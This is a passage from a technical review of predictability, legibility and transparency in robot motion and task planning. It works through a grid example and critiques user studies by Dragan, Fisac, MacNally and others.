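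On the grid, an ordinary opening does just as well if the observer expects the robot to take a shortest path, since going right twice leaves only one way to complete it. It does worse if the observer thinks the robot is sloppy. Suppose that β is 1 and the robot has gone right twice and up twice. Two more moves up would take it to B, but there are also five routes that take two moves longer, by stepping left and coming back. Each is about 7.4 times less likely than the direct route, but together they bring its probability below 0.6. Inside the corridor, the robot can't step sideways, so the remaining route has probability 1 for any β. A planner that maximized predictability after four moves would therefore choose the corridor, even if it had no other advantage. Fisac and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about continuous motion. Given a choice of two passages, their robot would take the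 narrower one, because it leaves less room for other continuations.

They tested the planner online with 242 people, of whom 200 passed the attention checks. Each participant watched three robots of different colors collect five or six targets scattered over a square. One robot took the shortest path, one maximized 1-predictability and one maximized 2-predictability. Participants saw the robot visit zero, one or two targets, depending on their group, and then clicked on the remaining ones in the order they expected the robot to visit them.

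People predicted best when the planner's t matched the number of targets they had seen. Before seeing any targets, they did best with the shortest path. After one target they did best with the 1-predictable robot, and after two with the 2-predictable one, although its lead over the 1-predictable robot was not statistically significant. The calculated probability of a correct guess had a correlation of 0.87 with people's actual accuracy.

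The set-up probably contributed to that correlation. Before the trials, participants practiced finding the quickest path around the targets themselves, so they had just rehearsed the cost function that the model attributes to them. The researchers also chose 15 layouts in which the three planners disagreed and the theoretical differences in predictability were large. The results support the model of how people extrapolate, but they don't show how often such gains would be possible in ordinary tasks.

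A second study, with 14 people, tested whether better predictions help with joint work. A wheeled robot had to shut down five power sources projected onto the floor. Participants used a phone to steer a small toy robot, which had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth power sources before the wheeled robot reached them. Each person did four trials with a shortest-path robot and four with a 1-predictable one. They succeeded significantly more often with the 1-predictable robot and predicted the order of its targets more accurately, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. This is stronger evidence than the online accuracy scores because participants had to act on their predictions. The four layouts also included some in which online participants had predicted the shortest-path robot more accurately.

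### When the opening is the surprise

Behavior can count as predictable even if it begins with something nobody expected. The unexpected start did little harm in the power-source task, because participants didn't need to be anywhere until the third stop, and the robot could use its first move as a hint. A surprising first move could matter more to someone standing next to the robot when it sets off.

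Online participants who saw two targets didn't prefer the 2-predictable robot to the 1-predictable one, and some complained about its strange starting points. Those who saw fewer than two targets saw the odd opening without the clear ending, and one of them wanted to "beat this robot against a wall."

Chakraborti and colleagues accept that a plan can be predictable after a prefix and inexplicable as a whole. Before the agent has moved, though, a predictable plan has to be one that the observer expects. Sreedharan and colleagues make the choice of moment explicit by giving the agent a penalty of

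Σ α<sub>i</sub> × (1 − P(rest of the behavior | first i actions))

where the designer sets a weight α<sub>i</sub> for each step. Putting all the weight on one step gives Fisac and colleagues' measure, and the planner can then use an unlikely opening for free. Spreading the weight makes early uncertainty count as well. Fisac and colleagues themselves expect a weighted combination to work best in practice.

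Even so, the penalty barely reflects surprise at the start. Before the grid robot moves, a given six-move route has a probability of at most 1/15, and the corridor has a probability near zero. Their penalties are therefore about 0.93 and 1, although people would find the six-move route normal and the corridor peculiar. An observer can fail to foresee a route without being surprised by it, but a measure based on guessing the whole remaining route hardly distinguishes such a route from a surprising one.

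In *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (Lepers, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), the observer guesses the agent's next action at each step, choosing the most likely one in their model and breaking ties at random. The agent minimizes the expected number of wrong guesses over the whole run. On the grid, going right twice and then up leads to one wrong guess on average, because the observer has an even choice between up and right at each of the first two steps and no doubt afterward. Going up four times and then right leads to two. The corridor also leads to at least two, since the observer is sure to guess wrong when the robot turns into it. An unexpected opening now adds wrong guesses, so the agent will choose one only if it avoids more wrong guesses later than it causes.

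In the mazes, this agent prefers corridors to open rooms, which have many equally short paths, and it will take a longer path to use a corridor. If it has to cross a room, it heads for a wall that leads to the exit and follows that wall. Seventeen people watched three agents go through seven mazes and predicted every move with the arrow keys. One agent chose at random among the actions on shortest paths. Another chose among those actions by a fixed order of preference. The third used the new planner. The table shows the average number of wrong guesses per person.

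| Agent | Mazes 1–5 together | Maze 6 | Maze 7 | Average response time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.6 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 612 ms |
| Fixed preferences | 4.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 482 ms |
| Predictability planner | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 420 ms |

The planner did best in maze 6, the largest, where its path was only two moves longer than the shortest one. Many participants found its first choice there surprising, particularly if they had already watched the other agents, but they still made about a quarter as many mistakes as with the agent that had fixed preferences. An unexpected move may also cause more errors than the model assumes. Some participants said they planned their key presses several moves ahead, so one unexpected move often led to two or three errors. The wrong guesses in the table include these errors.

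An odd opening can therefore make behavior more predictable overall, even when the measure counts the surprise of the opening itself. The word "predictable" is harder to justify when a planner ignores any surprise before step t. Such a plan is predictable from step t onward, and anyone who has to react earlier needs to know that limit.

### Chance and habit

Another reason Lepers and colleagues worked step by step is that when the results of actions are partly random, an agent can't commit to a whole trajectory, and an observer can't reasonably try to guess one. Treating every possible trajectory as a separate hypothesis also becomes unmanageable, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

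When actions have uncertain outcomes, predicting the agent's next action is different from predicting where it will end up. One of the mazes has two corridors that take the same time on average, but one has slippery cells, where a move may carry the agent one cell or two. An agent planning to make its actions predictable has no preference between the corridors, while one planning to make its position predictable avoids the slippery corridor, even though this requires a move that the observer doesn't expect.

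*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* extends this approach to an observer who can't see everything. The observer must estimate where the agent is before betting on its next action or position. The agent knows what the observer has seen, so it can work out the observer's likely bets and choose its path accordingly.

The results for the first five mazes suggest that habits can also make an agent predictable. People quickly learned the habits of the agent with fixed preferences, so they made fewer mistakes with it than with the planner. Similarly, if the grid robot always goes right before it goes up, an observer who has watched it a few times can foresee its entire route before it moves, even though there are still 15 shortest routes.

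Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, base their whole definition on this kind of regularity. They study agents that learn from reward by trial and error, which have no incentive to be regular and which many training methods push to act more randomly. Their measure is the entropy rate, the long-run average uncertainty about the agent's next state given its current one. The uncertainty at a state x is

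−Σ P(x, y) log P(x, y)

where P(x, y) is the probability that the agent goes from x to y, and the sum runs over all possible next states y. It is zero if the agent always goes to the same next state. The training method maximizes reward minus a constant k times the entropy rate, so k determines how much reward the agent will give up for regularity. In simulated robotics and driving tasks, the agents became much more predictable and still earned close to the best possible reward.

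This definition doesn't require a known goal or an assumption that the agent is efficient. A robot that took the corridor every day would have an entropy rate of zero on that route and would count as perfectly predictable, but only to someone with enough past data. A visitor who had never seen the robot would expect it to take one of the short routes.

### Announcing the next actions

A robot can also remove the ambiguity by announcing what it will do. *Projection-Aware Task Planning and Execution for Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* describes a robot that shows holograms to a person wearing a mixed-reality headset. The robot is stacking lettered blocks to spell BRAT, but the available letters could also spell BOAT or COAT. Before it starts, it displays an arrow above the R, the only letter in BRAT that neither other word contains. Displaying the whole word would require a separate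 hologram for every possible goal, and knowing the goal doesn't generally tell the observer which plan the robot will use.

Some announcements make the robot's route easier to predict than others. Suppose the grid robot can mark one cell it will pass through. A marker on (1,2) leaves nine of the 15 shortest routes possible, while a marker on (2,0) leaves only one. Chakraborti and Sreedharan's robot compares announcements in this way, looking for the one that fits the fewest of the other plans it might have had.

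The planner can also take announcements into account when it chooses the plan, by minimizing a weighted sum of the plan's cost and the remaining ambiguity. If the robot may spell BAT, CAT or ACT, it chooses BAT because the B identifies the word. If BRAT is also allowed, the B could indicate either BAT or BRAT. Depending on the weights, the robot then either spells the longer word BRAT and points to the R, or spells CAT or ACT and points to the C, which leaves both of those words possible.

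When the person is also building a word, the robot's most useful announcement may be which blocks the person can't use. In another example, the possible words are ART, RAT and COB, and the robot has decided on ART. It marks the A as unavailable, which leaves the person with COB. The person can respond by claiming a block in the display, and the robot then makes a new plan.

These holograms can show that an action will happen at some point but not when or in what order, and the robot can't announce every action. Chakraborti and Sreedharan demonstrate the system on block-stacking tasks but don't measure whether it helps people predict the robot's actions.

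The advantage of an announcement over an odd opening is that it can come before the robot moves. If the grid robot marks the corridor cell (3,2), the observer knows the shortest route through it from the start and can stay out of the way, but still doesn't know why the robot is making a detour.

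## Legibility: behavior that reveals the goal

A person working near a robot often doesn't know what it is trying to do. If the grid robot might be going to A or B, the observer has to work out which one before judging its route or predicting the rest of it. Dragan and colleagues call motion legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Speed is part of the definition because almost any motion reveals its goal by the time it ends.

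Legible motion need not be the motion people expect. Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate this with handwriting. Most people write in a diary out of habit, with little effort, and take more care over a note to someone else. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl but might not be able to read it.

### The probability of each goal

Dragan and Srinivasa calculate P(prefix | *g*), the probability that a robot with goal *g* would begin this way, by dividing the total weight of the trajectories to *g* that begin with the prefix by the total weight of all trajectories to *g*.

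The weight of a trajectory is exp(−C), where C is its cost in the observer's model. Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, derives this from the principle of maximum entropy. If we know only the average cost that the observer expects the robot to incur, many probability distributions fit. The exponential one is the least biased because it adds no other assumptions about which trajectories the observer favors.

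Costs add up along a trajectory, so the weight of the whole is the weight of the prefix times the weight of the completion. This gives

P(prefix | *g*) = exp(−cost so far) × W(here, *g*) / W(start, *g*)

where W(x, *g*) is the total weight of all trajectories from x to *g*. A robot's hand can take infinitely many trajectories, so W is an integral, and a hard one. Laplace's method approximates it by treating the cost near the cheapest trajectory as a quadratic function, which is easy to integrate. The result is exp(−lowest cost) times a factor that depends on how steeply the cost rises around that trajectory. If the cost function really is quadratic, the factor is the same for every goal and cancels, which leaves the formula introduced earlier, with β at 1:

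P(*g* | prefix) ∝ P(*g*) × exp(−[cost so far + cheapest cost from here to *g* − cheapest cost from the start to *g*])

Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use half the integral of the squared speed as the cost. This cost is quadratic, and the trajectory that minimizes it is a straight line at constant speed. When the cost also includes obstacles, the factor can differ between goals and the formula becomes less accurate.

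On the grid, the detour in the bracket is the number of extra moves. The table is for an observer who initially considers A and B equally likely.

| Moves so far | Robot's position | Extra moves if the goal is A | Extra moves if the goal is B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Up, up | (0,2) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Right | (1,0) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Right, right | (2,0) | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
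| Right three times, up once | (3,1), inside the corridor | 6 | 2 | 0.98 |

Moving up brings the robot closer to both goals and doesn't reveal which one it is heading for. A single move right makes B about seven times as likely as A. Entering the corridor adds two moves to the journey to either goal, so it doesn't change their relative likelihood. The corridor route is inexplicable to an observer who knows the robot is going to B, but it reveals B as well as the direct route does.

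The probability can't rise above 0.98 on this grid. A and B are four moves apart, so the extra moves for one goal can exceed those for the other by at most four.

### Early clues and exaggeration

To score a whole trajectory, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over time and give earlier moments more weight. In discrete steps, the score is

legibility = Σ f(t) × P(true goal | behavior up to t) / Σ f(t)

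where f(t) might be T − t for a trajectory that takes T steps. A simpler version in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) has no such weights and just maximizes the probability of the real goal after the current prefix. That version depends heavily on when the observer looks. All 15 six-move routes to B give it a probability of 0.98 at the end, but they differ greatly along the way.

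| Route to B | Moves | Weighted legibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Up four times, then right twice | 6 | 0.53 |
| Right twice, then up four times | 6 | 0.95 |
| Through the corridor | 8 | 0.96 |

The robot can be legible here without taking a longer route, by making its sideways moves first. The corridor route scores slightly higher only because it is longer, so the less certain first move makes up a smaller part of its average. If we score both routes over the same eight steps, with the robot on the shorter route waiting at B for the last two, the difference disappears.

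In many real scenes, no efficient route reveals the goal from the outset. When two bottles stand close together, the straight paths to them almost coincide at first. Dragan and Srinivasa start with the straight path and repeatedly adjust it in whatever direction raises the legibility score. If the goal is the bottle on the right, the robot's hand swings out to the right, away from the other bottle. This is exaggeration, a classic principle of animation, and it emerged from the optimization without anyone programming it in.

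The closer together the goals are, the more the hand has to exaggerate its movement. But if the target is between two other possible goals, swinging to either side suggests one of the others, so the most legible path is straight. If we add a third goal at (0,4) to the grid, a robot going there can't raise that goal's probability above one third under the formula, and a single step sideways lowers it to about 0.11.

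Legibility can also conflict with keeping clear of obstacles. In one example, a wall stands on the side away from the other goal, and the most legible path passes much closer to the wall than an observer would expect. The method may also find a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, so the result can depend on where the search starts.

### Counting the goals that remain

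The taxonomy by Chakraborti and colleagues defines legibility without probabilities. A prefix is more legible the fewer goals it leaves possible in the observer's model, and ideally only the true goal remains. (Planning researchers call a plan j-legible if it leaves at most j goals.)

The count depends on which plans the observer considers possible. If the observer expects only shortest routes, one move right rules out A, because every route to A that begins this way has at least eight moves. By the same reasoning, the third move right rules out B and leaves no goal, even though the probability of B is still 0.98. If the observer considers every route possible, neither goal is ruled out before the robot stops. Allowing two extra moves works better here. A remains possible after one move right, and only B remains after two, even if the robot then enters the corridor.

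Counting shortest routes also leaves out the observer's prior beliefs. If the observer thought A was ten times as likely as B, one move right raises the probability of B only from 0.09 to 0.42. A is still more likely, but an observer who counts shortest routes has already excluded it.

The two measures can rank prefixes in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten possible goals. After one prefix, the true goal has a probability of 0.9 and the other nine share the rest. After another, eight goals are impossible and the remaining two have a probability of 0.5 each. An observer who has to guess the goal is much better off after the first prefix, but counting the remaining goals favors the second. Counting makes more sense when the observer needs to be certain that the agent is not pursuing a particular goal, such as one that would bring the agent into the observer's path.

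### Do people read legible motion faster?

Dragan and colleagues tested their definitions in 2013 with a hand or a dot moving toward one of two nearby targets. They used three characters: a dot on a screen, a person whose head they cropped out of the video so that viewers couldn't use gaze to guess the target, and HERB, a wheeled robot with two arms. For each character, they designed one trajectory that scored higher on predictability, in the older sense of matching expectation, and one that scored higher on legibility. They recruited 432 participants online and measured each property with a different group.

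In the legibility part, each person watched one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came. The legible trajectories averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing at random times would average 2.5. The difference is statistically significant but small: the type of trajectory explains about 2% of the variation in scores. The difference was clearer for the dot and HERB than for the person. Viewers of the human reach usually answered correctly but took longer, perhaps because people have firm ideas about how a human arm moves.

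In the predictability part, participants imagined and drew the path they expected the character to take to a known goal. They then watched both trajectories and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had expected. The predictable trajectories were rated 0.8 points higher overall. The researchers count this as support for their hypothesis for the dot and the human, although the p-value they report for the human is 0.28, which would not be significant.

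The prediction failed for HERB, whose legible trajectory matched people's expectations at least as well as its straight one. Dragan and colleagues then asked five other people how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. Two people expected it to come from the side, one because its hand was so big that it might otherwise knock over the other object, and one because a robot would be more careful than a person. Of the other three, one expected it to move one joint at a time, one to grasp the bottle from above, and one to push against the other object for support.

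This is a problem for legibility as well as predictability because both scores use the same cost function. If observers disagree about which movements are efficient, they may also disagree about which goal a movement serves. Some experience with the robot may help. In a later study, 16 people first saw HERB reach for an object in a different place, and about 70% then chose the straight trajectory as closer to what they expected. Dragan reports this as significantly above chance, but if each person made one choice, at least 11 of the 16 would choose that trajectory by luck about one time in ten.

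### When exaggeration goes too far

An algorithm that maximizes legibility may exaggerate a movement without limit. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) shows that with the squared-speed cost, the probability of the right-hand goal keeps rising as the hand moves farther to the right. The formula compares how well the two goals explain the movement, and although both explanations get worse, the right-hand goal's advantage keeps growing. (On the grid, where the cost is the number of moves, the advantage stops growing at four.) A person watching such an exaggerated movement would presumably wonder whether the robot was broken.

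Their solution is to maximize legibility subject to a limit on cost:

cost of the trajectory in the observer's model ≤ L

The paper writes the cost limit L as β, which is unrelated to the β of noisy rationality. Once the trajectory reaches the limit, the method in effect maximizes legibility − λ × cost, where λ is just large enough to keep the cost at the limit. The paper calls the set of permitted trajectories a trust region because the model of the observer is trusted to hold there.

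To find out where the limit should be, the researchers showed 297 people a dot moving slowly toward one of two goals. Each person saw one path, either the straight one or the most legible one with L at 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320, and stopped the video when they knew the goal. Every path with L at 20 or above was significantly more legible than the straight one. Scores peaked at 40 and then leveled off. The researchers had expected scores to fall but found no significant decline.

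The individual answers explain why. At the highest limits, people tended either to guess right away or to wait until the dot had nearly arrived, so the scores contained little information about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people answered after watching only the first half of a trajectory. Those who saw the path with L at 40 were more confident and more often correct than those who saw the straight path or the most exaggerated one, with L at 320. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal.

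The drop in confidence is plausible, but the p-value printed for the comparison between 40 and 320 is 0.45, which doesn't match the printed test statistic of 2.43 and may be missing a zero. The evidence for the "neither goal" result is much stronger (p < 0.001). That result also points to the underlying fault in the formula, which divides all the probability among the listed goals and leaves none for any other explanation. Dragan describes the trust region as a rough way to keep such an explanation improbable and acknowledges that someone has to tune or learn the limit. The experiment used one scene and a dot, so 40 is no guide to the right limit for a robot arm.

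Task planners have a similar problem. Persiani and Hellström generate up to 200 plans for the true goal and choose the one with the highest average legibility over its steps, minus a penalty of γ times its length. They tested this on nine standard planning domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table shows some of the averages, relative to the optimal plan, for an observer who sees every action.

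| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus activities | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid navigation | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

Without a penalty, block-stacking plans were more than six times as long as necessary. Persiani and Hellström trace this to loops of actions that can raise the score indefinitely. Once the goal is clear, each extra step adds another clear moment, which is why averaging over steps encourages such loops and also slightly favored the grid's corridor. With γ at 0.1, plans were close to optimal but lost almost all the extra legibility. The trade-off also varies greatly between domains, so a designer can't choose one penalty for every task. In the campus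 domain, plans became 32% more legible and 10% longer, while in grid navigation they became 3% more legible and 35% longer. These legibility scores come from a model of the observer, and the study did not test whether people would agree with them.

A designer can also make the degree of legibility an input instead of setting a limit. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* describes a system that learns from many curved paths, each labeled from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, produces a path with the requested label, and another model turns the path into robot actions. In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the paths became steadily more legible as the label increased.

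At the top setting, a simulated robot arm reaching for the red block scored 3.88 on a measure of its distance from the other block that gives early positions more weight. A standard diffusion model scored 3.05, and an earlier method that produces only highly legible motion scored 3.85. Since the new method scored about the same as the earlier one, its advantage is control over the level of legibility. The evaluation didn't test whether people could perceive the different levels. The labels are also ranks within the set of paths. The researchers call 0 the most predictable setting, but it corresponds to the middle of the ranking, and a path there isn't necessarily the shortest.

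### Legible motion in joint work

Recognizing a goal sooner is useful if people can act on it. In a study of physical collaboration that Dragan reports in the thesis, 18 people prepared tea orders with HERB. The robot reached for one of several colored cups, and the participant had to work out which one and gather ingredients from bins of the same color. For the order that mattered most, the two possible cups were close together and far from the robot. Each participant worked with three types of motion:

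- Functional motion came from a standard planner that only tries to reach the goal without collisions.
- Predictable motion was efficient and fairly direct.
- Legible motion exaggerated the reach toward the correct side.

Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took by far the longest with functional motion, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because Dragan generated several functional trajectories and picked the least legible. With another order, for which the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

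Some participants who had inferred the right cup early lost part of their head start by hesitating over the ingredients and looking back at the robot to check. The total time for the order was lower on average with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Still, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion, which would be unlikely if the type of motion made no difference, so legible motion probably saved a little time.

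Twelve participants liked the legible motion best. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the predictable motion, and some complained that the predictable motion was "inefficient", though it was the efficient one, or that it started toward the wrong cup. Their ratings of legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91. Apparently, people who find a movement helpful conclude afterward that they would have expected it. A questionnaire at the end of a task is therefore a poor way to tell legibility from predictability. The 2013 experiment did better by having people draw what they expected before they saw anything move.

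A robot can also use legible motion to show what it believes about someone else's goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, study robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick, and the robot infers which object they want and helps to reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in similar directions, the user can't tell from an efficient movement whether the robot has understood, so they keep steering even when they could let go. The robot therefore chooses the movement that maximizes

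λ × legibility + progress toward the inferred goal

Here, legibility is the logarithm of the ratio between two likelihoods. The first is how likely a user who wanted the inferred object would be to make the movement, and the second is how likely a user who wanted the most easily confused alternative would be to make it. Legibility is zero when the movement fits both objects equally well. If the robot has guessed wrong, a clear movement toward the wrong object lets the user see early that they need to correct it. The robot takes more control only when it is confident and as it nears the object.

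Liu and colleagues tested the system with 20 people in a simulation and 15 using a real robot arm. Participants understood the robot's beliefs better and put significantly less effort into steering than with ordinary assistance. The system scores one movement at a time, so the robot can respond immediately to unexpected input, but it doesn't plan an early clue as it would with Dragan and Srinivasa's score, which covers a whole trajectory.

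When a robot and a pedestrian approach each other in a hallway, it may be more useful for the robot to reveal on which side it will pass than where it is going. Its efficient path already makes the destination obvious without exaggeration, because a robot going the other way would have no reason to take it. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared signaling the destination with signaling the passing side. Their 45 participants walked back and forth placing stickers at each end of a hallway while a robot came toward them. People moved more smoothly when the robot signaled its passing side, particularly if it could update that side during the encounter. They also rated it as more competent and less demanding to deal with.

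The mathematics is nearly the same, except that the goal set contains ways of passing instead of places. Goyal and colleagues also divide the costs in the exponential by a number λ that represents the pedestrian's inattention. With λ at 2, one move right on the grid would raise the probability of B to 0.73 instead of 0.88, and as λ grows, the observer learns less from any movement. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted participants move smoothly, although their ratings didn't consistently reflect this. Smooth walking may be the better measure, since someone busy with another task can adjust their path without forming much of an opinion about the robot.

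Legible behavior can also help software agents that infer each other's goals. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) simulated pairs in which a leader knew the order of the targets and a follower had to infer it from the leader's actions. One task was to collect six food items by meeting at each one, and the other was to catch seven fleeing prey. The study compared a leader that acted optimally with one trained to choose actions that pointed clearly to the current target.

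In the foraging task, Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each type of leader on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with the legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the sizes. On the other two, the difference was only about one step (38 against 39 on a 5 by 5 grid, and 54 against 55 on an 8 by 8 grid). With the legible leader, the follower identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on grids up to 8 by 8, and roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger ones, where the leader had more room to make its target clear. Faria and colleagues count the earlier identification on the smallest grid as significant, despite a p-value of 0.08.

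With fleeing prey, the advantage shrank as the grid grew.

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, optimal leader | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | about 113 | about 90 |
| 15 × 15 | about 135 | about 135 |
| 20 × 20 | about 315 | about 315 |

On the 15 by 15 grid, the follower still recognized the next prey sooner, but the team was no faster overall. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that heads straight for its prey gives the other prey less chance to cluster, which makes up for the less obvious signal. They also warn that clear intentions could help an opposing team prepare. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the prey keep as far as they can from all the hunters without inferring which of them the leader is after.

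## Transparency: a conveyed goal or a disclosed mechanism

The legibility score rewards a robot for keeping its goal clear all the way to the end. In some tasks, though, the observer only has to learn the goal once. MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, define a planning problem in which the agent must convince the observer of its true goal and is finished as soon as the observer is sure enough. Elsewhere in robotics, "transparency" usually means instead that people can find out how a machine makes its decisions.

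### Acting to be understood

MacNally and colleagues see two difficulties with having a robot announce its goal. Both sides have to know the language or code, and a person supervising a team of robots couldn't follow them if they all spoke at once. Communicating through actions requires only a shared idea of what normal behavior looks like. They compare it to experiments in which an adult kept bumping into a closed cupboard to show a toddler that they wanted to put something inside.

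The bumping doesn't help the adult open the cupboard, and transparent planning also allows actions that convey a goal without advancing it. In one example, a robot's goal is to stack lettered blocks to spell BASH, but the observer knows only that the word is either BASH or HABS. The best first move for either word is to put the H on the table, so that move wouldn't help the observer tell which one the robot is spelling. The robot instead picks up the S and builds ASH on top of the B. This makes BASH the obvious guess, but the robot now has to take the tower apart before it can build the real word. If it thinks the observer still isn't convinced, it can take the A off and put it back on.

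### The observer stereotype

The underlying model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent assigns a probability to every possible state. Here, each state combines a world state with a candidate goal. The robot's grid has 30 cells and there are two candidate goals, so there are 60 states. At the start, the pairs "(0,0) and A" and "(0,0) and B" each have a probability of 0.5. The robot knows its own goal, so these probabilities are its estimate of what the observer believes.

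A move changes the robot's cell with certainty. To work out how it changes the observer's beliefs, the planner runs a plan recognizer, a program that infers an agent's likely goal from its actions. MacNally and colleagues call the recognizer and the prior probabilities together an observer stereotype. They consider three:

- The strict observer, from Ramírez and Geffner's earlier work, assumes that agents always choose an optimal plan.
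- The tolerant observer uses the cost comparison from their 2010 paper.
- The landmark observer looks for actions that every plan for a goal must include. It favors goals with many such actions among those observed, and gives less weight to a goal that shares them with many others.

These observers would draw different conclusions from the same moves on the grid. The table shows the probability of B, with β at 1 and equal priors, and includes Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for comparison.

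| Observer | After one move right | After two moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 1 |
| Tolerant | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Landmark | no information | no information |
| Dragan and Srinivasa's formula | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The landmark observer learns nothing because no single move belongs to every route to A or to every route to B.

### When the goal counts as conveyed

The task is complete when the probability of the true goal exceeds that of every other goal by at least 1 divided by the number of goals. With two goals, the true one needs a probability of at least 0.75. The rule weakens as the number of goals grows. With ten goals, an observer could give the true one a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09. The true goal would then count as conveyed, even though the observer thinks the agent is probably pursuing a different one.

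MacNally and colleagues acknowledge that other stopping rules are possible, and a fixed threshold is easier to interpret. With a threshold of 0.85, the grid robot completes the task with one move right if the observer uses Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, but the tolerant observer would need to see a second move right.

MacNally and colleagues suggest that the robot then switch to an ordinary planner that only pursues the goal. The grid robot would continue into the corridor, its own most efficient route to B, even if this looks odd to the observer.

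### Choosing the next action

The planner looks for actions that quickly bring the observer close to certainty. It treats the observer's probabilities for A and B as a point and measures the distance to (0, 1), which represents certainty that the goal is B. This distance is 0.71 at the start and 0.17 after one move right. A plan's score is the negative of the average distance over its steps, so a plan that convinces the observer early scores higher than one that does so only at the last step.

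There are too many plans to check them all, so the search discards any state that contains nothing new. A state is new if it includes a fact about the world, or a probability for one of the goals (to two decimal places), that no earlier state included. The search stops when it finds a state in which the goal counts as conveyed, and the agent takes the first action toward that state. If the search finds no such state, the agent heads for the highest-scoring state examined. The agent then repeats the search for its next action. Because the recognizer must run for every state, the planner also uses quick estimates of plan costs instead of exact ones. Choosing an action took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds on average, depending on the domain.

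### Results with simulated observers

MacNally and colleagues compared their planner with LAMA, a standard planner that only tries to reach the goal. They used 184 problems from nine domains, including grid navigation, logistics and a simplified board game, and counted how many actions each planner needed before the simulated observer's beliefs met the stopping rule. The last column below gives the range, across domains, of the average ratio of their planner's count to LAMA's.

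| Observer | New planner faster | LAMA faster | Tied | Relative number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 141 | 1 | 42 | 0.44–0.85 |
| Strict | 136 | 8 | 40 | 0.37–0.83 |
| Landmark | 30 | 56 | 98 | 0.96–1.92 |

The planner always modeled the observer as tolerant, so the first row shows how well it does when that model is roughly right. It also did well with the strict observer, who reasons about costs too. With the landmark observer, it was often slower than a planner that wasn't designed to communicate. One reason is that repeated gestures, like lifting the A and putting it back, delay the necessary actions this observer relies on. MacNally and colleagues describe their planner as overfitted to observers who reason about costs.

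No people took part, so the results don't show which stereotype is closest to a human observer. They also leave out what happens after the goal is conveyed. In the blocks example, the count would include building ASH but not taking it apart, so a planner can convey the goal sooner and still take longer to reach it.

### Is transparency the same as legibility?

Chakraborti and colleagues describe the two notions as equivalent and give them a single entry in their taxonomy. In both, an observer has to infer the goal from behavior, and both reward early confidence before the stopping point. They differ in what happens after that point. The table uses Dragan and Srinivasa's formula and their legibility score to compare four ways for the grid robot to reach B.

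| Route to B | Moves until B reaches 0.85 | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Right twice, up four times | 1 | 0.95 |
| Right, up four times, right | 1 | 0.88 |
| Right, left, up four times, right twice | 1 | 0.61 |
| Up four times, right twice | 5 | 0.53 |

The first three routes complete the transparent task equally fast. On the third, however, the robot immediately goes back to its starting cell, and the probability of B falls to 0.5 and stays there for the next four moves. This greatly reduces legibility but does not affect transparency, because the task is already over.

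A route can also be the most legible one available without conveying the goal. This happens if the robot is going to a third possible goal at (0,4), whose probability can't rise above one third. The transparent task then has no solution, but the routes can still be ranked by their legibility score, and going straight up ranks highest.

The taxonomy's claim is more plausible if we measure legibility as the taxonomy does, by counting the goals that remain possible. If the observer expects only shortest routes, one move right leaves B as the only possible goal, so that move is both perfectly legible and enough to convey the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues make the same point with their own grid, where the first action of a legible plan can be a complete transparent plan. But they also include Dragan and Srinivasa's work under legibility, which scores the whole trajectory.

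The two are closely related but not equivalent. A threshold is enough if the observer has to make a single decision and is watching when the robot gives its clue. If the observer might start watching later, or needs to stay sure of the goal, the robot should keep its goal clear for longer.

### Access to the robot's decisions

In the wider literature on robots, an agent can be transparent without making its movements informative. Wallkötter and colleagues found that all the definitions they reviewed, whatever the term being defined, concerned telling people about a robot's inner workings, which can include its reasoning and limits as well as its goals.

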